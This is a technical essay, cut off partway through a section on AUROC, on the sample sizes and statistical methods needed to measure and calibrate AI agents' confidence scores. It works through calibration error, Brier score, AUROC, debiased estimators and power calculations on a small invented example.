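# How many agent runs it takes to measure and calibrate an AI agent's confidence, and what they cost

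## Why an agent's confidence has to be checked with few runs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Agents book flights, repair software and answer research questions, and they often fail. Some failures cost money or are hard to fix, so people who deploy agents want a probability of success for each attempt. They can then accept the likely successes and send the doubtful attempts to a person.

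To test whether an agent's confidence can be trusted, one compares the confidence recorded for each finished attempt with the result. This is quick for ordinary question answering but slow for agents, because each data point is a complete job with many model calls and tool calls, followed by a verdict on the outcome. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) lists the resulting scarcity of data as one of the subject's basic difficulties and deliberately uses a simple method because of it.

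### Runs, labels and confidence scores

A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a chain of turns, each with an action, an observation and a state of the environment. Its example is an agent that books flights. The agent asks the customer for an ID, looks up the account in a database, asks about dates or budget if these are unclear, and continues until a stopping rule ends the run.

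A finished run has a success label $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A program can assign this label. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has customer-service tasks with a simulated customer, and in the telecom tasks a program checks the final state, such as whether the customer's mobile data works. Free-text answers need a judge. Zhang and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and on a sample its verdicts agreed with those of human experts 90–95% of the time, so some labels in such a study are probably wrong.

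A run's confidence score $c$ is a number from 0 to 1, meant as the probability that $Y=1$. The agent may state it in words, or a researcher may compute it from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. A calibrator is a fitted function that turns these raw signals into a better score.

### The metrics, worked on ten runs

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Formally, $P(Y=1\mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that the score $c$ takes. No finite sample can verify this exactly, because a continuous score hardly ever takes the same value twice, so researchers use summary measures instead. We compute these below for ten invented runs.

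| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence $c$ | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Outcome $Y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The *signed gap* is mean confidence minus success rate:

$$\text{signed gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-Y_i).$$

The agent's mean confidence is 0.55 and half its runs succeeded, so the gap is +0.05. A positive gap means overconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a signed gap, so this agent's confidence may be further off than the small gap suggests.

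*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling. One sorts the runs into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and averages the gaps weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\bar Y_m-\bar c_m\bigr|,$$

where $\bar Y_m$ and $\bar c_m$ are the success rate and mean confidence in bin $m$. With two bins split at 0.5, runs A to E have mean confidence 0.80 and success rate 0.60, a gap of 0.20. Runs F to J have mean confidence 0.30 and success rate 0.40, a gap of 0.10 the other way. The ECE is $0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.10=0.15$, three times the signed gap.

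The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac1n\sum(c_i-Y_i)^2$. Lower is better. For the ten runs it is 0.235. Run B, a failure at confidence 0.90, contributes 0.81 of the 2.35 total squared difference.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one,

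$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_i>c_j\mid Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0),$$

with ties counting half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. Run A outranks all five failures, C and D outrank four each, F outranks three and H two, so the AUROC is $18/25=0.72$. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For scale, Oh and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69 for the stated confidence of two models on τ²-Bench.

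A *conformal threshold* is a rule for acting on a score, not a grade for it. It is a cut-off, set from labelled runs, that keeps an error rate below a chosen level $\alpha$ on average. The recipe that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out is short: take the scores of $n$ labelled examples and use as the cut-off

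$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest score}.$$

Suppose we want to limit how often a failed run is accepted. We then use the confidences of the five failures: 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. With $\alpha=1/3$ the formula picks the fourth smallest, 0.60, so we accept only runs above 0.60. If the next failed run comes from the same distribution as these five, it will pass with probability at most one third. This guarantee holds however bad the score is, but Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a worthless score makes the procedure useless. The rule also doesn't guarantee that two thirds of the accepted runs succeed, because that depends on how often the agent fails as well.

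Calibration can be useless in the same way. Give all ten runs a confidence of 0.5, the base rate of success. The signed gap is 0. The ECE is 0 as well, since every run lands in one bin whose success rate is 0.5. By either measure the constant beats the original scores, and yet it cannot tell a single success from a failure, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point in general and connect it to an old decomposition of the Brier score:

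$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\bar Y(1-\bar Y).$$

Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, resolution is the credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, and the last term depends only on the base rate. For the constant forecast, the first two terms are zero and the score is 0.25. The original ten scores do a little better, at 0.235, because their resolution outweighs their miscalibration. AUROC, by contrast, does not detect miscalibration. Halving every confidence in the table leaves it at 0.72, while the signed gap drops to −0.225.

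In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of the fifteen language models tested had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, which is what a constant forecast of 25% earns when it is right a quarter of the time. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Calibration error can even be zero for a model that always answers wrongly, if it always states 0% confidence (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

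### What chance does to a small sample

One lucky run can change all of these measures. If run B had succeeded instead of failed, with everything else unchanged, the signed gap would go from +0.05 to −0.05, and the agent would look underconfident instead of overconfident. The ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, the Brier score would fall from 0.235 to 0.155, and the AUROC would rise to 0.875.

This sensitivity is variance, or how much an estimate would change if one repeated the study with fresh runs. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent runs, the typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. One agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst pass and 32.4% in its best, and across twelve configurations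 the gap between worst and best was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not remove the gap. An estimate meant to hold for new tasks is less certain than these figures suggest, because it also depends on which tasks happened to be chosen.

An estimate can also be biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the study would still differ from the true value. ECE is biased in this way because it uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. This is called binning bias.

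Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of people prefer the second. A study of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 people about 30% of the time. A small study passes the significance test only if its sample has an unusually large majority, so the published effect is too big and occasionally points in the wrong direction. In a study of agent runs, the effect might be ten points of overconfidence or the advantage of one confidence method over another.

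A run has only one outcome label, so counting its steps does not add independent outcomes, even though a run may contain dozens of steps and an agent can state its confidence at each. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains agents to report confidence at each step and labels every step with the outcome of its attempt. If a fifty-step run fails, all fifty labels are 0. Intervals that treat the steps as independent are therefore too narrow, as Hathidara notes of some of the paper's own. Pooling steps can also inflate a score. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a predictor that used only step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.681 for the trained confidence.

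Labelling each step separately does not help much either. Many routes lead to the same goal, so it is often unclear whether a given step was correct. Even perfect step labels would not settle whether the agent's confidence in the whole run is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of a two-step agent whose steps each succeed half the time. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 0.25 for the run. But if both steps depend on a single coin toss, the run succeeds half the time when they need the same face and never when they need opposite faces. The step scores are identical in both cases, so only finished runs can distinguish them.

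### Three jobs for the same runs

Fitting a calibrator, setting a threshold, and measuring how well the result works all require labelled runs. A run used for one of these steps gives biased evidence for the next.

A simple calibrator called histogram binning replaces each confidence with the observed success rate of its bin. Fitted on the ten runs in the table above, it gives runs A to E a score of 0.6 and runs F to J a score of 0.4. Its ECE on those same runs, with the same two bins, is exactly zero. It would be zero for any agent and any original scores, because each bin's score is compared with the same success rate it was set to. Testing the calibrator on ten new runs would show how well it works.

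Overfitting also distorts thresholds, though less visibly. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator has 48 inputs, so fitting it to a few dozen runs without regularization can push the scores of nearly all the failures in those runs towards zero. A threshold set from those scores is then far too low, and new failures score above it. The conformal guarantee does not cover this case, because Angelopoulos and Bates require examples that were not used in training. They suggest about 500 as a moderate number. Testing the threshold on the runs used to set it is also uninformative, because the formula fixes the error rate on those runs in advance.

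The clean remedy is to divide the data. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the standard arrangement of separate training, calibration and test sets. Cross-validation needs fewer runs. The calibrator is fitted on four fifths of the runs and scores the remaining fifth, and the process rotates until every run has a score from a calibrator that wasn't fitted on it. Zhang and colleagues do this, and *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) also reports AUROC, Brier score and ECE on out-of-fold scores. Some leakage can remain. Zhang and colleagues chose their calibrator's penalty from fifteen candidate values by its average performance across folds. Unless such a choice is made using only the training portion, it makes the reported figure a little too good.

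Some thresholds can be set without knowing which runs succeeded. *ReDAct* (2026) describes an agent that hands uncertain steps to a larger model, with a cut-off chosen so that the handovers match a budget. The episodes used to choose the cut-off also supplied reported results, but this reuse is less of a problem than it sounds because the choice doesn't depend on outcomes. A bigger worry is that the larger model never acted in those episodes, so the scores may shift once it does. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) avoids a calibration set by repeating each task and accepting only unanimous results. This method matched a conformal baseline fitted on 70% of the tasks and tested on the rest, but it saves fewer runs than it seems to because every prediction now takes several.

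### Thousands of questions, dozens of tasks

Studies of question answering have enough data to divide. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) bases its calibration diagrams on 14,042 multiple-choice and 5,000 short-answer questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 3,270 true/false questions from one collection and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from another.

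The usual agent test sets are roughly 10 to 100 times smaller. GAIA, whose questions call for web browsing, files and several tools, has a public validation set of 165 questions, which both Zhang and colleagues and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used in full. Writing such questions is slow, and *GAIA* (2023) estimates that each takes two hours of annotator time, including checks. τ²-Bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. For telecom, Barres and colleagues wrote a program that generated 2,285 tasks, and kept 114. The full set recombines faults from only fifteen groups, so its tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Newer benchmarks are also small. *DeltaScience* (2026) has 65 tasks with five trials each, and *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on 26 tasks, which gives 78 observations of only 26 different problems.

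With one run per task and a success rate near one half, the 95% margin on that rate is about 14 percentage points either way for the 50 airline tasks, 8 points for GAIA validation, and less than one point for 14,042 questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) sorts stated confidence into 15 intervals. The average interval would hold more than 900 of the 14,042 questions, but only three or four of the 50 airline runs. Dividing those 50 runs equally among fitting, threshold-setting and evaluation would leave 16 or 17 for each.

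## Calibration error from small samples: theory and simulation

With two bins, the ten invented runs in the previous section had an ECE of 0.15. Suppose the agent had been perfectly calibrated, so that run A had a 95% chance of success, run B a 90% chance, and so on down to 20% for run J. The ECE would still average 0.147 over all the ways those ten runs could have turned out. An ECE of 0.15 from these ten runs is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

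The measured ECE also depends heavily on the number of bins. The same ten runs give an ECE of 0.05 with one bin, 0.15 with two, 0.21 with five bins of two runs each, and 0.41 when every run has its own bin.

### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent

If an agent is calibrated and a bin holds $n_b$ runs, all at confidence $p$, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The bin's success rate therefore varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. This variation causes binning bias. In a bin of five runs at confidence 0.7, the gap between the success rate and the confidence cannot be zero, because the success rate can be 0.6 or 0.8 but not 0.7.

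If the scatter is roughly normal, its average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulators that needed a baseline for its own calibration checks, adds this up over the bins:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}]\approx\frac1n\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\sum_b\sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}.$$

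With $B$ bins of equal size and the same $p(1-p)$ in each, this simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is the floor, the average ECE that chance alone produces for a perfectly calibrated agent. Halving it takes four times as many runs or a quarter as many bins. The table uses $p(1-p)=0.2$, which means a success probability of about 72% or 28%.

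| Runs | Floor, 5 bins | Floor, 10 bins | Floor, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.080 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.044 |

For the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set, one run each, the ten-bin floor is about 0.09.

The normal approximation needs enough runs in each bin, by a common rule at least five expected successes and five expected failures. At $p=0.72$ that means 18 or 19 runs per bin, or over 180 for ten bins. The rows for 50 and 100 runs have fewer than that with ten bins, but the error is small. The exact binomial sum gives 0.168 instead of 0.160 at 50 runs, and 0.114 instead of 0.113 at 100. The approximation is less accurate for sparse bins at extreme confidences. For a single run at confidence 0.95, the formula gives 0.174, while the exact value is 0.095.

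The table also assumes that the scores fill all ten bins evenly. Scores that bunch together in equal-width bins lower the floor because the sum has fewer terms. If 80 of 100 runs fall into one bin and 20 into another, the floor is 0.048 instead of 0.113 at the same outcome variance. If all 100 runs are near confidence 0.95, where outcomes vary less, the floor drops to 0.017. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* therefore recommends computing the floor from the actual bin counts. In its example of a queueing model with 1,000 test cases, going from five bins to fifty raised the ECE of the same model from 0.025 to 0.059 and the floor from 0.019 to 0.056.

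Some researchers square the gaps instead of taking absolute values. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derive the floor of that version exactly, without a normal approximation, for a calibrated predictor whose scores are uniform between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{squared ECE}]=\frac{B}{6n}\Bigl(1-\bigl(1-\tfrac1B\bigr)^n\Bigr).$$

Ten bins and 100 runs give 0.017, and the square root of that, 0.13, is on the same scale as the table.

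### Errors that coarse bins hide

Using fewer bins lowers the floor but can make the estimate smaller than the true calibration error. Imagine an agent that gives confidence 0.6 to bug fixes, which succeed 80% of the time, and 0.8 to new features, which succeed 60% of the time. If a single bin holds equal numbers of each, its mean confidence and success rate are both 0.7, so the measured gap is zero even though every confidence is wrong by 0.2. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how sampling adds error to the averages in each bin and how binning can conceal opposite errors within one.

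Binning can hide calibration error even with unlimited data. The true calibration error is $\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(Y=1\mid c)-c\bigr|$, the gap between the success rate and the confidence at each exact score, averaged over scores. A binned version computed from unlimited data is never higher than this. In a finite sample, chance raises the estimate, which works against the downward bias from binning. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, conclude that ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error, even on average.

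They also bound the total. For equal-width bins, the average distance between the ECE and the true error is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{B}+\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}},$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the success rate can change as confidence changes. The first term is the cost of coarse bins and the second is the cost of thin ones. The sum is smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and the bound then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. Bins that hold equal numbers of runs have the same rates.

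The theory fixes only how fast $B$ should grow with the number of runs, so $n^{1/3}$ is not itself a rule for choosing $B$, although *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of language models, does report ECE with $n^{1/3}$ bins alongside the usual 10 and 15. The cube root is 4.6 at 100 runs and 10 at 1,000, but minimising the bound with $L=1$ already gives about ten bins at 100 runs. The bound is then 0.57, which is far too loose to show how accurate an ECE is.

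Calibration error is hard to estimate without the smoothness constant $L$. Exact scores rarely repeat, so a finite sample cannot show whether the success rate rises smoothly with confidence or jumps up and down between neighbouring scores. Chatterjee and Barber restate an impossibility result for squared calibration error. If the scores can take any value in an interval around $c$, then for every estimator there is some distribution of outcomes for which its average is off by at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. At $c=0.5$ that is 0.125. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves a similar result for ordinary ECE and concludes that a method that guarantees low ECE without assumptions about the data must usually return a step function, as histogram binning does. Fitting a smooth logistic curve does not provide this guarantee.

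An agent that states only a few confidence values, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, avoids this difficulty. Each value can have its own bin, so opposite errors at different values can't cancel out within a bin, and only the chance error remains.

### Simulations with a known answer

The true calibration error can't be known from real data, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated data for which they knew it. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of confidence scores and another to the accuracy at each confidence. They then drew new scores and outcomes from these curves, 1,000 datasets at a time. Because they had set the accuracy curve themselves, they could compute the true error and subtract it from the average estimate to find the bias. They measured error as a root mean square, which gives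 extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models and shrank as the true error grew. With 200 samples, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or of 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. Even with 5,000 samples, the estimate for a calibrated model could be off by two percentage points. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. For calibrated models with uniformly distributed scores, it was four or fewer, well below the usual 15.

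Bias in the standard ECE also led to poor choices of recalibration method. For each of the ten classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used the standard ECE to choose among three methods, then compared the choice with their best estimate of which method was right. The choices matched for three classifiers, compared with seven when they used their own estimator.

That estimator, the monotonic sweep, divides the runs into bins with equal numbers of runs and increases the number of bins one at a time until the success rate no longer rises from each bin to the next. It then uses the last number of bins before that happened. Its average absolute bias was about 30% lower than that of a debiased ECE with 15 equal-count bins, although the debiased version was better for perfectly calibrated models. The sweep assumes that higher confidence never goes with a lower success rate. Roelofs and colleagues defend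 this assumption for classifiers trained by maximum likelihood, but their defence does not extend to a number an agent writes down at the end of a task. The assumption would be false for an agent that is most confident about the tasks it has misunderstood.

They recommend equal-count bins in general, because these had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* found instead that equal-count bins gave a higher floor than equal-width bins. Part of the disagreement probably comes from squaring. In a squared ECE, a calibrated bin adds $p_b(1-p_b)/n$ to the floor however few runs it holds, so the sparse middle bins of an equal-width scheme raise the floor considerably. In the ordinary ECE, sparse bins add little.

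A separate simulation measured how often a test based on calibration error would detect a miscalibrated model, with the false alarm rate held to 5%. The test needed more than 10,000 samples to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500, it reliably detected only errors above 10%. Most agent benchmarks have fewer than 500 samples, and their runs are often less independent than simulated ones.

### Estimators with less bias

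The chance error in a squared gap has an identifiable source, which makes it possible to remove. Write $u_i=Y_i-c_i$ for the difference between a run's outcome and its confidence. The squared gap in a bin is $(\sum u_i)^2/n_b^2$. Multiplied out, it contains the square of each $u_i$ and the products $u_iu_j$ of different runs. For a calibrated agent with independent runs, the products average zero. The squares are never negative, and they produce the floor. The debiased estimator drops them:

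$$T=\frac1n\sum_{b}\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{i\neq j\,\in\, b}u_iu_j.$$

Each bin needs at least two runs. For the ten invented runs in two bins, the ordinary squared ECE is 0.025 and $T$ is −0.0275. $T$ can be negative, although the true value cannot, because it has to average zero when the true value is zero. The correction does not stop opposite errors inside a bin from cancelling, and it does not make the estimate less variable.

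Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, put an interval around $T$. The usual recipe of estimate plus or minus two standard errors fails here because the scatter of $T$ shrinks like $1/n$ for a calibrated model and only like $1/\sqrt n$ for a miscalibrated one. Their procedure replaces a negative $T$ with zero, builds a normal interval whose lower end cannot go below zero, and then decides separately whether zero itself belongs in it. Zero is included when

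$$T<\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma_0}{n\sqrt w},$$

where $w$ is the bin width, $z_\alpha$ is a normal quantile and $\sigma_0$ depends only on the range of the scores. Taking square roots at the end returns the interval to the scale of confidence. For scores that fill the range from 0 to 1, $\sigma_0^2=2\int_0^1c^2(1-c)^2\,dc=1/15$. With 100 runs, ten bins and a 90% interval, the cut-off for $T$ is 0.0105. A debiased calibration error of up to about 0.10 is then compatible with perfect calibration.

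In simulations with 100 data points, these intervals had the intended coverage, whereas bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often when the calibration error was small. Sun and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of four language models on 100 business ethics questions. The ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37%, 14%, 9% and 7%, but only the first model was significantly miscalibrated.

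The theory behind the interval assumes independent runs, a success rate that changes smoothly with confidence, and scores spread over the whole range so that every bin fills up as data accumulate. Agents that mostly report 0.9 or 0.95 confidence violate the last assumption. In one simulation with scores crowded towards one end and only ten bins, the interval's coverage fell below the target.

Chatterjee and Barber estimate calibration error without bins or tuning parameters. They sort the runs by score, multiply each run's $u_i$ by the next run's, and divide the sum of these products by $n$. Neighbouring runs have nearly the same confidence, so each pair acts as a tiny bin. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the calibration gap rises and falls across the range of scores. The basic version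 assumes no tied scores, so stated confidences need the extension for ties.

Their method also gives a test that rejects calibration at the 5% level when the estimate exceeds $1.645\sqrt{\overline{c^2(1-c)^2}/n}$, where the bar denotes the average over runs. For 100 runs with uniform scores, the cut-off is 0.030, or 0.17 on the scale of confidence. The cut-off for the debiased estimator with ten bins is 0.0134, or 0.12. Using only neighbouring pairs guards against error from a jagged calibration curve but discards pairs that would help if the curve is smooth. Wide bins seem better when there are few runs and no reason to expect a jagged curve.

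Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by trying to correct it. They fit a calibrator $\hat g$ by cross-validation, which gives every data point an out-of-fold corrected score $\hat g(c_i)$. For ordinary ECE, the estimate comes down to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(c_i)-c_i\bigr)\,(Y_i-c_i).$$

The estimate depends only on the direction of each correction. If the calibrator lowers a score, the run contributes $c_i-Y_i$, which is positive on average when the agent was overconfident at that score. A correction in the wrong direction lowers the expected estimate. On average, the estimate is therefore below the true error, or equal to it if every correction is in the right direction. This requires no smoothness assumption, but the held-out runs must be independent of the runs used for fitting, so all runs of one task belong in the same fold.

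Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class prediction problems with artificial labels and a known calibration error. When estimating ordinary ECE, V-ECE came out too high in 13 to 34% of trials, depending on the calibrator, while most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data did so in 69 to 98%. The default version of V-ECE, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, was as accurate as plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins, and a simple parametric calibrator was slightly more accurate. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 samples, so the benchmark is weak evidence about 50 or 100 agent runs. With so few runs, a calibrator with two or three parameters is a safer choice than boosted trees.

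### The calibrated null

Another approach leaves the biased ECE uncorrected and compares it with the values a calibrated agent would get with the same scores. The distribution of those values is the calibrated null. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an algorithm for this test, which for agent runs goes as follows.

1. Compute the ECE from the real scores and outcomes.
2. Keep all scores and bins fixed. For each run, draw an artificial outcome that is a success with probability $c_i$ and a failure otherwise.
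3. Compute the ECE of the artificial outcomes, with the same bins.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example $m=999$.
5. Count the artificial values that are at least as large as the real one. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is $(k+1)/(m+1)$.
6. Report the mean and the 95th percentile of the artificial values next to the real ECE.

In the worked example of *Classifier Calibration*, the observed error is 0.1787. About 1.6% of the 1,000 artificial values exceed it, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the classifier is calibrated. For the ten invented runs with two bins, a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of 0.15 or more 71% of the time.

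*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) uses almost the same p-value, $1-r/(m+1)$, where $r$ counts the artificial values less than or equal to the real one. The two formulas differ only when an artificial value ties with the real one. Ties are common with only ten runs, and using the paper's formula, which doesn't count them toward the p-value, would cut the 71% to 23%. Counting them is the cautious choice.

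The method works for any calibration statistic and needs no extra runs. It accounts for bunched scores and doesn't rely on a normal approximation or assume smoothness. Lin and colleagues require it when researchers compare an agent's calibration at different points in a run. In their data, the error at the worst point looked much larger than the pooled error, but the calibrated null explained most of the difference.

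The test assumes that the runs are independent given their scores. If an agent attempts each task five times, the five outcomes tend to agree, and step 2 doesn't account for that. The null distribution is then too narrow and the test rejects too often. The test also assumes that the scores don't come from a calibrator fitted on the test runs. A large p-value can mean that the agent is calibrated or that the sample is too small, so it helps to repeat the simulation with, say, ten points of overconfidence built in and see how often the test detects it.

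### What a signed gap costs

The signed gap is enough to answer many practical questions, and it has no binning bias because it doesn't use bins. *ConfidenceBench* reports it alongside ECE and the Brier score to show the direction of the error.

If outcomes have variance 0.2 around their true success probabilities, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.2/n}$, provided the gap is about the same for all runs. To detect a true gap of $\delta$ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs

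$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{1.57}{\delta^2}$$

independent runs.

| True gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 |
| 10 points | 157 |
| 5 points | about 630 |
| 2 points | about 3,900 |

Read the other way, 50 runs can reliably reveal an overconfidence of 18 points, and 100 runs one of 12 or 13.

Now suppose that an agent is overconfident by ten points at every level of confidence, and that a researcher tests its ten-bin ECE against the calibrated null. By a normal approximation with equal-sized bins, this test has slightly under 50% power with 157 runs and needs about 300 to reach 80%. ECE therefore needs about twice as many runs as the signed gap to detect the same error, and it doesn't show whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. The extra runs are justified only if errors may cancel, as for an agent that is overconfident on hard tasks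 and underconfident on easy ones. Splitting the runs at the median score and computing a signed gap for each half is a low-cost intermediate step, although each half needs its own 157 runs to detect a ten-point gap.

V-ECE has a direct connection to this. If its calibrator lowers every score, its estimate is exactly the signed gap.

### The Brier score and the calibration slope

The Brier score has no binning bias either, but most of its value doesn't come from miscalibration. If every run has a true success probability of 0.72, an agent that always reports 0.72 has an expected Brier score of 0.20. Overstating confidence by ten percentage points on every run adds only $0.1^2=0.01$. With 100 runs, the standard error of the score is about 0.02, twice that increase.

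Comparing two sets of confidences on the same runs removes much of the noise. Suppose one set is too high by ten points ($\delta = 0.1$) and the other is exactly right. The difference between their squared errors averages $\delta^2$ per run, with a variance of $4\delta^2\times0.2$. Detecting this difference in Brier score with 80% power takes about 630 runs, four times as many as detecting the ten-point gap. The ratio is the same for any $\delta$. The Brier score is still the right measure for choosing between confidence methods that also differ in how well they separate successes from failures.

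The calibration slope detects a different fault, confidences that are too extreme or too timid. One fits a logistic regression

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=a+b\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Calibration implies $a=0$ and $b=1$. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. These errors can cancel completely in the signed gap.

A wider spread of scores gives a more precise estimate of the slope. With outcome variance 0.2 and a standard deviation $s$ of the log-odds $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, the standard error of $b$ near calibration is roughly $1/\sqrt{0.2\,n\,s^2}$. A 95% interval of plus or minus 0.2 therefore takes about 480 runs if $s=1$ and about 1,900 if $s=0.5$. Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so one has to move them towards 0.5 first, and with few runs the size of that adjustment can noticeably change the estimated slope.

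### Sample-size rules from medicine

Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem for longer. A model that predicts an outcome such as death within a year needs checking on new patients, and the outcome may be rare and slow to arrive. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2016), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome and preferably 200 or more. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, asked for at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it before drawing a flexible calibration curve, which shows the observed risk at every level of predicted risk.

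These rules count the rarer outcome. An agent that succeeds 72% of the time needs about 360 runs to produce 100 failures and about 710 to produce 200. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs 1,000 and 2,000 runs. Attempting each of GAIA's 165 validation questions once cannot meet either rule.

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model with a binary outcome* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaced fixed counts with a calculation. The researcher decides how precise each measure has to be, calculates the sample size each one needs, and uses the largest. The measures include the calibration slope and the ratio of observed to expected events. For an event rate $\phi$, the standard error of the logarithm of that ratio is about $\sqrt{(1-\phi)/(n\phi)}$. To estimate the ratio to within about 10% either way, an agent with a 70% success rate needs about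 165 runs, and one with a 30% success rate needs about 900. The second agent needs more runs because 10% of a lower rate is a smaller absolute difference. The signed gap measures absolute differences, and the two agents need the same number of runs to estimate it with a given precision.

The procedure carries over to agents better than the fixed counts do, because one can choose a tolerable error, estimate the success rate and the spread of the scores from a small pilot, and calculate the number of runs before paying for them. However, clinical formulas usually treat each patient as an independent observation, and running an agent ten times on each of 50 tasks does not produce 500 independent observations.

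## AUROC from small samples: theory and power

The success-failure pairs used to compute AUROC aren't independent, even when every run is of a different task. The ten invented runs had an AUROC of 0.72 because 18 of their 25 pairs were correctly ordered. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.72\times0.28/25}=0.09$. The actual standard error is about twice as large, because each run belongs to five pairs. For example, run B, the failure at confidence 0.90, ranks above four of the five successes and so accounts for four of the seven wrongly ordered pairs.

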